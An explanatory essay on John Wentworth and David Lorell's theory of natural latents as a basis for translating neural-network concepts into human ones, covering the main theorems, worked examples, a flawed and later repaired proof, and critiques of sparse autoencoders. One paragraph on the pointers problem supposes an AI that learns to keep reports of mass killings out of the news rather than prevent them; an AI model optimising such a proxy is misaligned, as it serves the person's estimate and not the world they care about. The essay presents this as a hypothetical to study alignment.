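# Lorell and Wentworth's natural latents as a foundation for interpretability

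## The problem of translating a network's variables into human concepts

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. To turn an input into an output, a network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can read every activation exactly, but they usually can't tell what the activations represent, such as whether some combination of them tracks what a person means by "tree" or "temperature". John Wentworth and David Lorell treat this as a problem of translating between two sets of concepts. They propose basing the translation on "natural latents", which are variables that account for the dependence between two parts of the world and that an observer can work out from either part alone.

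Wentworth is an independent researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant list includes $35,000 for his early work on how concepts form. In *The Plan* (2024), one of his yearly reports, he called natural latents "our big thing" of late 2023. He and his collaborator Lorell set out the main theorems in *Natural Latents* (2025).

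### Two models with the same predictions

The essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?* introduces the problem with two people, Alice and Bob, who watch the same long run of numbers. Alice thinks the numbers come from repeated rolls of one biased die. She does not know the bias (six probabilities, one for each face), but she learns a little more about it from each roll. Bob models the numbers with a large, complicated neural net, and nothing inside the net is labeled "bias". Yet whenever they try to set up a bet on a future number, they find they would offer roughly the same odds.

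Alice and Bob each have a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over what they can observe and further variables that help explain it. The observables are the parts of the world about which they make the same predictions. Here the first hundred numbers could be one observable, X1, and the next hundred another, X2. A variable that nobody observes directly, such as the die's bias, is a latent variable, or latent, which Wentworth and Lorell write as Λ. An agent's ontology is the full set of concepts or internal variables it uses to model the world. These terms describe what a network does and don't require it to store a table of probabilities.

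If M stands for a model, its predictions about the observables alone come from averaging over everything the latent might be:

P[X = x | M] = Σ_λ P[Λ = λ | M] · P[X = x | Λ = λ, M]

(For a continuous quantity, like the bias, an integral replaces the sum.) Alice and Bob agree on the observables when the left-hand side is the same in both models for every possible x. The latents appear only on the right-hand side, where the sum removes them, so the two models can agree on the observables and still have different latents.

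Wentworth and Lorell require the agreement only for the chosen observables, so Alice and Bob may have learned from different data and may disagree about everything else. This matters for AI because a network may well have trained on material that no human has read through. Alice and Bob do have to agree on how to divide the observed world into X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X1 and X2 as separate in space or time, but the mathematics does not require this separation.

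Philosophers have long known that predictions don't determine the model behind them. Wentworth and Lorell take the point from W. V. O. Quine, who wrote in 1975 about "empirically equivalent" systems of the world, theories that make exactly the same testable predictions but have radically different internal structure. The Pólya urn, a standard construction in probability, gives an example. The urn starts with six balls, numbered one to six. After each random draw, the ball goes back in with a new ball of the same number. Alice, meanwhile, is predicting the rolls of a die whose bias she doesn't know. If she starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely, her probability for any sequence of rolls is identical to the probability of drawing the same sequence from the urn. If 30 of the first 100 numbers are sixes, for example, the probability that the next is a six is 31/106, about 29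 percent, in both models. No amount of further data about the numbers could separate the two models, even though the die's bias never changes and the urn's contents change at every draw.

Two people talking to each other face the same problem. In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell imagine Alice and Bob listening to a story in which a fox jumps. Each listener updates some variable in their own model of the world. If we idealise both as reasoners who predict by finding the shortest computer program that reproduces their observations, and they run on slightly different computers, the programs they find may have different functions and variables. It is then unclear what it would mean for Alice and Bob to agree that the fox jumped, because the variable that Alice updated may not exist in Bob's program.

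The same relation holds between a language model and its human readers. The model can produce text with nearly the same statistics as human text even if its internals are "wildly different" from a human's (*Why Care About Natural Latents?*). In principle, there might be no faithful mapping between the two ontologies. Wentworth and Lorell do not expect the mismatch to be that severe, for empirical reasons.

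### Evidence that concepts converge

Children often learn a new word from a handful of examples, and sometimes from one. In their essay on semantics, Wentworth and Lorell show how little information that is. Suppose a child sees one million bits at a given moment, and any yes-or-no function of those bits could be the meaning of "dog". There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. An example labeled "dog" or "not a dog" supplies at most one bit toward choosing among them, so the child would need around 2^1,000,000 examples. That number has some 300,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Children need only three or four examples, so they must rule out nearly all the possible meanings before they hear the word.

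The calculation rules out a learner who starts by treating every function as equally plausible, but it is weaker evidence about minds in general. A child and a parent have the same kind of brain, and this alone could make both think of the same few candidates, even if those candidates might look arbitrary to a different kind of mind.

The evidence from neural networks therefore carries more weight in the argument. Wentworth and Lorell cite 2023 work by Cunningham and colleagues, who used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to find many human-interpretable features inside language models. Networks also resemble one another. Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that different modern networks are converging on common internal representations, and engineers have successfully grafted parts of one network onto another and merged several networks into one. The merging results seem to be weak evidence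 at best when the merged networks began as copies of the same model, as is common. Networks may also come to resemble each other, and us, because they train on the same human writing.

 Copies of one model have the same internals from the start, so their fitting together afterwards is weak evidence that separate networks converge.

Even strong evidence of this kind would only show a tendency. A researcher could not use it to determine whether a particular network has a particular concept, or whether the match will hold in unfamiliar situations. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also want a guarantee, in the form of a property that someone can check in one model and that ensures a translation into any other model of a broad class. They also have in mind scientists who want to know which of their concepts will survive in future theories, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general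 relativity.

Wentworth wants definitions that hold up against an adversary, not just ones that look reasonable on paper. *The Plan* (2023) illustrates this with a secure electronic device that might leak information by radio. If its designers ensure only that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside, a clever adversary can still extract information, because correlation captures only one simple kind of dependence. If they instead make the mutual information zero, the leaked signal carries no information about the internal ones, so no analysis can recover any. Wentworth accepts an approximate match between concepts, provided that it stays approximately right everywhere, including in regions nobody tested.

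### Circuits and concepts

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* divides interpretability into a "conceptually easy" and a "conceptually harder" version. In the easy version, researchers try to reduce a network to a simpler circuit that computes the same thing. This can take a lot of work, but it is conceptually easy because it is fairly clear what would count as success. In the harder version, they try to map something inside the network to something outside it, particularly to things in the environment that people also represent in their heads.

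A researcher might prove that Bob's whole net does the same job as a small circuit of a few dozen additions, divisions and comparisons. With this simplification, the researcher could predict the net's output without running the net, but would still not know whether any quantity in the circuit is what Alice calls the bias of the die. To find out, the researcher also needs a criterion for when a quantity in one model is the same as a quantity in another.

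In the 2023 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth stresses that the harder version of the problem requires both finding the right units inside the network and accurately representing the human concept to which they are matched. Researchers commonly represent the concept with a word or short phrase. If someone labels a pattern of activations "honesty", the pattern may track something that merely accompanied honesty in the examples tested. Or the label may fit the pattern, but readers may take "honesty" to cover cases that the pattern does not. Wentworth would prefer a mathematical description to a verbal one because he thinks robust engineering depends on mathematical representations. In the essay on semantics, he and Lorell compare present practice to throwing darts in the dark, without a clear idea of the target or of what a dart has hit.

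Lorell and Wentworth think most of the value for alignment lies in the harder version. They assert this as a general claim about interpretability more than they argue for it, but it follows fairly directly from their view of what human values are.

### Why alignment needs the translation

In *The Pointers Problem*, an essay from 2020, Wentworth concludes that human values are functions of latent variables in human models of the world. People cared about trees, friends and the happiness of strangers long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so their values cannot be about complete physical descriptions of the world. Their values cannot be about sense data either, because someone who plants a tree wants it to be healthy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that it is. The pointers problem is to say which variables in the environment, or in another agent's model, correspond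 to the latents in human models, if any do, and what "correspond" means.

His main example is an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In some of these worlds a genocide is under way in an obscure country, but most of the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks those worlds as highly as the peaceful ones. A few pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news. It would then have learned to improve the person's estimate of the world rather than the world itself, which is what the person cares about.

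Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures does not remove the difficulty, because they would have to foresee the consequences. Their models may not include some actions at all, just as a premodern person's model would not have included genetic engineering. Observing people's choices does not remove the difficulty either, because choices depend on a person's estimates. They reveal nothing about how much that person values the happiness of people their choices will never affect.

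An AI trying to help therefore inherits the errors in the human model of the world if it adopts that model, but if it keeps its own, the latents that human values refer to may be undefined. Some of these latents will have no counterpart anywhere, such as the happiness of ghosts, which a person can care about. But Wentworth thinks many do. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one tree yields information about others.

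In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes a use for a working translation: find a good target among the AI's own concepts, such as what the user intends, find the internal process by which the AI searches for ways to reach its goals, and point that search at the target. He assumes that the AI has a suitable concept, or at least the means to express one, and that it has a general search process that can be given a new goal. He concedes that someone still has to choose the right target, and that the method as it stands is not robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Commenters mostly attacked the assumption about search. One pointed to the chess program Stockfish, whose search is fast because of shortcuts built for winning, and which would lose most of them if its goal became keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth answered another critic that many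 shortcuts come from the environment and help with any goal in it, as straight-line distance does for every route through a maze. If the critics are right about search, this use of the translation fails, but the pointers problem remains for any AI that is supposed to act on human values.

The first assumption affects the translation itself. A reader of *The Plan* (2025), in which Wentworth keeps the same outline, objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the architecture of the human mind and so be much less natural for an AI. A network that predicts human writing needs some way to anticipate what people say about love. But a variable that tracks how people use the word could be only a record of what humans mean, which *Why Care About Natural Latents?* calls a "quoted" human concept. The essay also requires the AI's own goals to connect to the structure that the human concept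 refers to. Alice and Bob see the same die rolls, but for love or humour it is much harder to say which two observables a person and a network would both be predicting.

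## The condition a variable must meet, and what it guarantees

Two suitable observables are easier to name in physics than for love or humour. In a gas that has settled to a uniform temperature in a closed container, let X1 be the exact state of one small region (the position and velocity of every molecule in it) and X2 the exact state of another region some distance away. An observer who doesn't know the temperature can learn something about X2 by examining X1, because fast molecules in one region suggest fast molecules in the other. Once the observer knows the temperature, examining X1 adds almost nothing, because the molecules' chaotic motion destroys other connections between distant regions. The temperature therefore mediates between X1 and X2. It is also redundant, because the observer could work it out very precisely from either region alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that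 meets both conditions a natural latent.

### Mediation and redundancy

In the exact case, a latent Λ meets the two conditions when:

Mediation: P[X1, X2 | Λ] = P[X1 | Λ] · P[X2 | Λ]

Redundancy: Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), for some functions f1 and f2

Interesting examples rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. For redundancy they use the conditional entropy H(Λ | X1), which is the average number of further bits that someone would need to specify Λ after seeing X1. Their measure for mediation equals the conditional mutual information I(X1; X2 | Λ), the number of bits that one observable still carries about the other for someone who knows Λ. The approximate conditions are:

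Mediation: I(X1; X2 | Λ) ≤ ε_med

Redundancy: H(Λ | X1) ≤ ε_red and H(Λ | X2) ≤ ε_red

"Temperature" here has to mean temperature rounded to some sensible precision, because it would take infinitely many bits to specify endless decimals.

Either condition is easy to meet without the other. A variable that always equals 7 is perfectly redundant, since it can be worked out from either region, but it explains none of the dependence between them. A complete copy of X1 mediates perfectly, because someone who already knows X1 can learn nothing more about it from X2. But the copy isn't redundant, because nobody could reconstruct every molecule in the first region from the second. The temperature is unusual in meeting both conditions.

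Whether a variable is a natural latent also depends on the choice of observables. The bias of a die is not redundant over single rolls, because one roll gives very little information about it. But if X1 is the first 500 rolls and X2 is the next 500, each half gives roughly the same estimate, so the bias, to a sensible precision, is an approximate natural latent.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

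The main theorem assumes, as before, that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and on how to divide them. It also assumes that the latents in each agent's model mediate between X1 and X2. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latents Bob uses. The theorem provides this guarantee if her latent is also redundant.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier essay with a short version of the proof, compares Bob's latent to a pipe between X1 and X2. Mediation means that information can pass between X1 and X2 only through the pipe. If Alice's latent can be worked out from either X1 or X2 alone, the same information is present at both ends, so it must have gone through the pipe. Anyone who knows Bob's latent can therefore work out Alice's.

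The argument takes only a few lines with entropies. Write Λ for Bob's mediator, Λ′ for Alice's redundant variable, and ε1 and ε2 for the redundancy errors H(Λ′ | X1) and H(Λ′ | X2). Someone who knows Λ but not Λ′ has H(Λ′ | Λ) bits left to learn. Split these into the bits that X1 would supply and the bits that would still be missing afterwards:

H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X1)

The last term is at most ε1, because X1 alone already leaves only ε1 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. For the other term, note that X1 cannot carry more information about Λ′ than about Λ′ and X2 together:

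I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X2; X1 | Λ) + I(Λ′; X1 | Λ, X2)

The first term on the right is the mediation error. The second is at most ε2, because X2 leaves only ε2 bits about Λ′ for X1 to supply. Adding everything up gives:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε1 + ε2

When all three errors are zero, Λ completely determines Λ′. None of the errors involves both Λ and Λ′, so the bound requires no further assumption about how the two agents' latents relate.

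The Pólya urn example applies the theorem to two models with very different internal structures. Let X1 be the first hundred numbers and X2 the next hundred. Bob believes the numbers are drawn from an urn. In his model, the urn's contents after a hundred draws mediate between X1 and X2, because the later draws depend on the earlier ones only through those contents. Bob has no variable for the bias of a die, but Alice can still use the contents of his urn to answer any coarse question about the bias that she could almost certainly settle from either hundred rolls alone, such as whether the die strongly favours sixes.

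### A worked example with coins

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a simpler case. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times (X1) and notes the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips (X2). The bias mediates exactly because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant because Carol can calculate it from the first batch and nearly always infer it from the second.

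Carol will be unsure only if the coin is close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so only about 6 percent of the possible coins are close enough to fair to leave her unsure. For those coins, the median provides up to one bit of information. This suggests an error of about 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058.

The paper's general bound allows the same error for both redundancy conditions, so it comes to 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so tracking the errors separately, as in the derivation above, lowers the bound to 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median, given the bias, is even lower, at about 0.041 bits when calculated directly from the spread of 1,000 flips.

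The median is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. If Carol learns only that heads came up more often, she can't tell a slightly biased coin from one that nearly always lands heads, and the exact count in one batch would still help her predict the other. The batches share almost 4 bits of information, and about 3 remain after she learns the median. The theorem still applies, because it requires one variable to be redundant and the other to mediate.

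### What follows for natural latents

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, so the theorem applies to it in two ways. Any other mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. In the gas, any set of variables that fully explains the dependence between the two regions must determine the temperature. The natural latent also determines every other redundant variable, which makes it the largest one. Anything an observer could learn from either region alone, such as whether the gas is hot enough to melt lead, is a function of the temperature.

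If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same observables, each latent determines the other. The two are then isomorphic, meaning they carry the same information under different labels, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. In the approximate case, each latent may leave a few bits or a fraction of a bit of the other undetermined, within the bound above.

Alice cannot relax the redundancy condition without losing the guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's. Bob is free to use any latent that mediates, and a copy of X1 or of X2 always does. Since he could use either one, Alice's latent must be a function of X1 alone and also of X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition. The same argument works with errors of up to ε bits.

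This converse depends on allowing Bob such crude latents. A trained network is unlikely to explain the dependence between two parts of the world by memorising one of them in full. If we could rule out such cases, a weaker condition than redundancy might be enough. Wentworth and Lorell claim necessity only for the case where Bob has no further constraints.

### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem is about what information a latent contains, not how hard that information is to extract. Suppose Bob's latent is the full list of molecular velocities in one region of the gas. Alice could easily calculate the temperature from this list if she knew which calculation to perform. If Bob encrypted the list, it would still determine the temperature, but Alice might have no feasible way to recover the temperature from it. The theorem also does not imply that a network encodes the variable linearly, as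 a direction in its activations, or that the network uses the variable to produce its output.

Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive reason to expect more. A system that has to pass predictions through a narrow channel benefits from keeping only the information it needs, which is the smallest mediator. A system that has to cope when some of its inputs fail benefits from tracking variables it can work out from any of several inputs. Both pressures favour natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell present this as a plausible tendency and don't prove it.

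The bound is also an average. If ε bits of uncertainty remain, the best guess at Alice's latent from Bob's is wrong at most ε/2 of the time, so with 0.058 bits the error rate is at most 2.9 percent. But the errors may all occur in the same rare situation. In an event with a probability of one in a million, Bob's latents could carry no information about a ten-bit concept, and this would add only a hundred-thousandth of a bit to the total. A small average error is therefore not enough to meet Wentworth's demand that a match also hold in untested regions.

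A useful natural latent may not exist for the chosen observables. An exact one exists only if X1 and X2 have some feature that always agrees and are independent given its value. For example, if X1 and X2 are strings of twenty random bits whose first ten bits always match and whose other bits are independent, the shared ten bits are an exact natural latent. But two fair coins that land the same way 90 percent of the time have no exact natural latent, because the only feature that always agrees is a constant, and fixing a constant leaves the coins correlated.

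Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, points out that any pair of observables has two crude latents. One is a constant, whose only error is the total information that the observables share. The other is a copy of one observable, whose only error is the uncertainty about it that remains after seeing the other observable. For the two coins, these errors are about 0.53 and 0.47 bits. Harwood and his collaborator Jeremy Gillen searched numerically over such pairs and found that the best variable that each coin alone nearly determines did hardly better than the crude ones. Since the coins share only about half a bit, errors of this size make the guarantee almost worthless.

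### Deterministic and stochastic latents

The definition of redundancy used so far is demanding, because each observable has to pin down the latent almost completely. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets it a deterministic natural latent. When Wentworth and Lorell first introduced natural latents, they used a weaker definition, which allows a stochastic natural latent. Each observable then has to carry nearly all the information that the two observables together give about the latent:

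I(Λ; X2 | X1) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X1 | X2) ≤ ε

A commenter on the essay *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrated the difference between the two kinds of latent with a mirror that fogs over and skin that gets goose pimples, both depending on the temperature. If the two changes happen at about the same temperature, someone who has looked at the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature by looking at the skin, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent. It is not a deterministic one, because neither observation reveals the exact temperature. The coarser fact of which side of the threshold the temperature is on would be a deterministic latent.

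Stochastic latents cover more cases, but their guarantee is messier. A stochastic natural latent still meets the conditions when the result of an unrelated coin flip is attached to it, so two such latents are guaranteed to match only in what they reveal about the observables. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell also had to assume that Alice's and Bob's latents are connected only through the observables. Alice could ensure this by redrawing her latent with fresh randomness. They later called that version "mediocre", mainly because this caveat ran through all of it.

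Lorell and Wentworth could drop the stochastic definition without losing generality if every approximate stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one that was nearly as good. This is easy to show in the exact case. For the approximate case, they offered a $500 bounty in April 2025 and published their own proof in August. The proof first resampled a stochastic latent Λ, replacing its value with a new one drawn from the distribution of Λ given X1 alone. The new latent depends on X2 only through X1, so it satisfies one redundancy condition exactly. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* was supposed to show that the error on the other redundancy condition grows at most ninefold. The rest of the proof improved the resampled latent as far as possible and merged values that gave identical predictions, which left a deterministic latent.

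Gillen and Harwood tried to tighten the ninefold bound and, after about 20 hours, found that the theorem was false. The proof works by shrinking all the errors, replacing the latent with a constant most of the time, and then using an approximation that treats small errors as squared distances. But the approximation requires the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities to be close to 1, and shrinking does not bring it closer. If one distribution gives an outcome a probability of 0.002 and the other gives it 0.001, dividing both by a thousand makes the difference tiny, but one is still double the other. Gillen and Harwood first produced an example in which the error grew more than tenfold, and later a family of examples in which it grew without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical work and attributed them to rounding.

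The flaw did not affect the main theorem of the September 2025 paper, which assumes deterministic redundancy. But it removed the reason to think that this assumption involved no loss of generality.

On 31 October 2025, Lorell posted a replacement for the resampling theorem. It measures errors with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and so can't become huge just because one of them gives some outcome a tiny probability. He proved that resampling eliminates one redundancy error and leaves each of the other two errors at no more than five times the sum of the original three. This repaired the first step of the argument, though with a different measure of error. The resampled latent is still random, so the result alone did not produce a deterministic one.

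A commenter had a language model write code to look for counterexamples to the replacement theorem, and the search found none. This adds little to the written proof, because the search treated every probability below 10⁻¹⁰ as 10⁻¹⁰, while some counterexamples to the original theorem used probabilities near 10⁻⁹⁰. The code also didn't test whether a deterministic latent exists.

Harwood and Gillen (2026) provided better numerical evidence on that question in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. They compared the best stochastic and the best deterministic latent for many small distributions, and the deterministic latent's total error was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic one's. They came close to a full proof for two fair, correlated coins. They had no good lead on the general case and suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle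 it within a year or two.

Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell posted a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, after about a month of work with AI models. For any two observables with finitely many values, and any stochastic latent over them, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most 1,771 times the sum of the stochastic latent's errors. The original conjecture is therefore true, but with a much larger constant than Wentworth and Lorell had hoped for. Others have since reduced the constant to 96 and shown that it can't be lower than about 1.95. The theorem limits only the total error, so the deterministic latent may mediate less well than the stochastic one.

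The size of the constant matters in practice because stochastic latents are easier to find in data than deterministic ones. A researcher can look for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. With a constant of 96, the errors of such a latent can total at most about 0.001 bits if the theorem is to guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 0.1 bits. With a constant of 2, they could total 0.05 bits. Lorell also wants a constructive proof, because the current one shows that the deterministic latent exists but gives no practical way to compute it.

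## Choosing what to look for inside a network

A researcher who accepts the theorem can test whether a variable meets its condition, but still has to choose which variables to test. Even Google's Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, has 26 layers, and each layer computes 2,304 numbers for every word or fragment of a word. Any function of those numbers could be the variable that matches a human concept. Researchers narrow the search by assuming what a concept looks like inside a network, and Wentworth thinks their assumptions are usually wrong.

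### Sparse autoencoders

The simplest candidate is the neuron, which outputs a single number. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons. The directions overlap, but this causes little interference if only a few features are active at once.

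A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to recover these directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual design. An encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers z, almost all of them zero. For Gemma-2-2B, z might have 73,728 entries, of which 160 are active. A decoder then rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed direction for each active entry:

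z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f sets negative values to zero, and in some versions small positive ones too. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, so it favors using few of them, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries. Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate an entry most strongly and labels the entry, for example as "Arabic text".

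The formula contains only activations, so training keeps a feature if it helps reconstruct them with few active entries, regardless of how the feature relates to the world outside the network. A natural latent must instead mediate between two observables and be recoverable from either one.

The two standards can favour different variables. Suppose a network models the gas from the earlier example. Every gas has a temperature, so a single temperature feature would be active on every input, which the sparsity constraint discourages. An SAE might do better with separate features for "cold", "lukewarm" and "hot", each active on a few inputs, and none of these would be the temperature. It might also keep a feature for the position of one molecule if this helped rebuild the activations, even though nothing in the other region of the gas reveals that position.

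### "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology"

This slogan comes from *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), where Wentworth illustrates it with an example set in an office. A manager splits a project between a team that piles up rocks and a team that tests widgets, and assumes that the teams only need to consult each other about office space. Someone on the widget team proposes paying to remove all the rocks, and perhaps installing a giant resonator that would shake the building. The manager sees no effect on office space and approves. The manager's division of the project does not follow the real connections in the work, and the only way to find a better division is to study the work.

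Wentworth thinks interpretability researchers repeatedly make the mistake of choosing a structure that is easy to measure and assuming that the network's concepts will match it. They have done this with neurons, directions in activation space, and low-rank components of weight matrices (simple patterns that together make up the matrix), though some of these are probably better choices than others. On this view, polysemanticity is a symptom of choosing the wrong structure. He compares this to modelling a network as a decision tree. The tree has to be enormous, so the modeller concludes that the network is hopelessly complicated, when the problem may be the decision to use a tree.

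Wentworth once believed that no choice of units would do better, because the world is messy at every scale. He changed his mind partly because of biology. Random mutations can connect almost any gene regulator to any other, yet real regulatory networks look nothing like random ones and are full of structure that people can understand. He also recalls that around 2014 most people expected neural networks to be inscrutable, and that Chris Olah's pictures of what neurons respond to surprised many of them. These cases are good reasons not to give up early, but they don't establish that every important concept has a clean unit somewhere in a network.

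This criticism applies only partly to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because training finds the directions instead of researchers picking them by hand. Researchers still choose the form by assuming that concepts are directions, that the directions add up, and that few are active at once. At the end of 2024, Wentworth accepted that sparse features often occur in the world, but thought they were probably far from a complete catalogue of what networks represent. He and Lorell do not reject the method outright, and they count SAE results as part of their evidence that concepts converge. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth mentions sparse activations as an approximate solution that turned up when he applied commutative diagrams, a more abstract tool, to neural networks.

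### Testing SAEs against randomness

If an SAE finds concepts that a network has learned, it should find far fewer in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on copies with random weights. A language model labeled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether highlighted words in other texts activated that feature.

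In the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained originals. They failed only in a control where the researchers replaced each word with fresh noise every time it appeared.

The likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about its input. Features in the random copies mostly responded to one or a few words, while those in the trained models responded to more varied words in later layers. So a good label shows that a feature tracks something, but not that the network learned it. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores of this kind can't show that SAEs find more in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing more there.

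Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from known random directions. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 directions. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE accounted for about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps exactly the k largest entries, recovered 43 percent, compared with 99.9 percent when all the directions were equally common.

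They then compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had some part fixed at random, this time on real language models. One version let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. Its labels scored 0.88, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. The random baselines also came close at detecting a concept from a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and at changing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

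These near-ties are a little less damning than they look, because the constraint left a lot of room for learning. The limit was a cosine similarity of 0.8, so a direction could rotate up to 37 degrees from its starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, the SAE did much worse at reconstruction (0.58 against 0.85) and at editing facts (about 0.6). At one sparsity level, though, it matched the trained SAE at detecting concepts, with 0.70 for both. The researchers suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with any given concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not as a verdict on the method.

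Both studies support Wentworth's complaint that researchers often aren't measuring what they think they are. The artificial test supports his point about units less well. In that test, the true ontology consisted of sparse directions, as the SAEs assumed, but three of the four types still missed most of it. A researcher can choose the right kind of unit and still fail to find the right ones, because the training objective does not single them out.

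In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs while accepting the poor results. They argue that SAEs do badly when someone already knows the concept of interest. In 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, SAE features predicted the answer no better than the raw activations did. This is unsurprising, because an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations. Asking a language model to mention a concept also works better than turning up the matching SAE feature.

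SAEs do better when researchers don't know what to look for. In one case, a model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". Researchers found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, and further experiments confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. A mistaken feature does limited harm in this kind of work, because researchers can check afterwards what each feature suggests.

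The translation that Lorell and Wentworth want involves both kinds of task. Someone searching an AI's concepts for a suitable target needs suggestions, and SAEs can supply them. Someone checking whether a particular feature is what people mean by "honesty" starts from a known concept and needs a criterion for a match, which the SAE objective does not include.

### Theory before iteration

Wentworth thinks researchers will seldom succeed without theory if they simply try one kind of unit, see where it fails and try another. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, he argues that experiments can sometimes reveal a bad choice of ontology, but that even then they mostly don't show how to fix it. And if researchers are not measuring what they think they are, they may not notice the failure at all.

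His analogy is an engineer in 1600 who wants to build a mile-high tower as soon as possible. Building ever taller towers would be a slow way to learn. The engineer would do better to test materials and work out how beams carry loads, and build the tower only near the end. Modern engineers can often build a new kind of bridge correctly the first time because they can test the parts separately and calculate how they will behave together. *The Plan − 2025 Update* states more generally that brute-force iteration usually works well only where theory has already narrowed down the options.

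Wentworth and Lorell get most of their feedback from ordinary physical systems. One of their exercises is to describe a rigid object as connected particles, as a grid of cells that light up where the object is, and as a mesh whose points change over time. A good definition of "object" should pick out the same thing in every description. They have also tried ideas in small simulations, including the Game of Life and a model of magnetism.

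The history of SAEs supports both sides. Researchers found that neurons were polysemantic and moved on to sparse directions, which are easier to interpret, so feedback led to a better unit. But they relied on a theory, the superposition hypothesis, to get there. The random baselines support iteration more clearly, because these ordinary controls exposed the weakness of the scores without requiring a theory of abstraction.

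Commenters on Wentworth's yearly reports have questioned how he balances theory and practice. One reminded him of his own earlier remark that theory running ahead of practice could be a sign that the theory was losing touch with reality. Wentworth answered that he worries more about the opposite danger, that findings about today's networks won't carry over to future ones. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* cited Francis Bacon's criticism that the Aristotelians leapt from a few examples to general principles. This commenter thought that natural latents lump together things as different as a particular tree and the category "tree", and that a sound theory would first need patient study of many particular words.

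Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents characterise the information that matters in the environment, but *The Plan − 2025 Update* acknowledges that they provide much less guidance on how to represent it. It also describes how training builds the structure of the environment into a network as a wide-open question. So even someone who knew that a network must contain the temperature would not know where in its activations to look.

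### Images or language

Most interpretability researchers study language models. At the end of 2024, Wentworth called this a mistake and argued for studying image generators instead, because he wants to know which patterns in the physical world a network has learned, and text is already a high-level human description of that world. A researcher studying a language model might learn how the words "human" and "dog" go together, but would still have the complicated task of working out what this implies for actual humans and dogs. An image generator has to build both out of pixels, so a researcher who traces how it does this learns about the lower-level patterns that make up a person or a dog and where the two tend to stand relative to each other.

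Several interpretability researchers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that an image is a grid of coloured dots showing a three-dimensional scene from one angle, which is much messier than text. People think in terms of objects such as chairs, and text already names those objects, while in an image they have to be recognised from the dots. Wentworth replied that this process of recognition is one of the main things interpretability has to understand.

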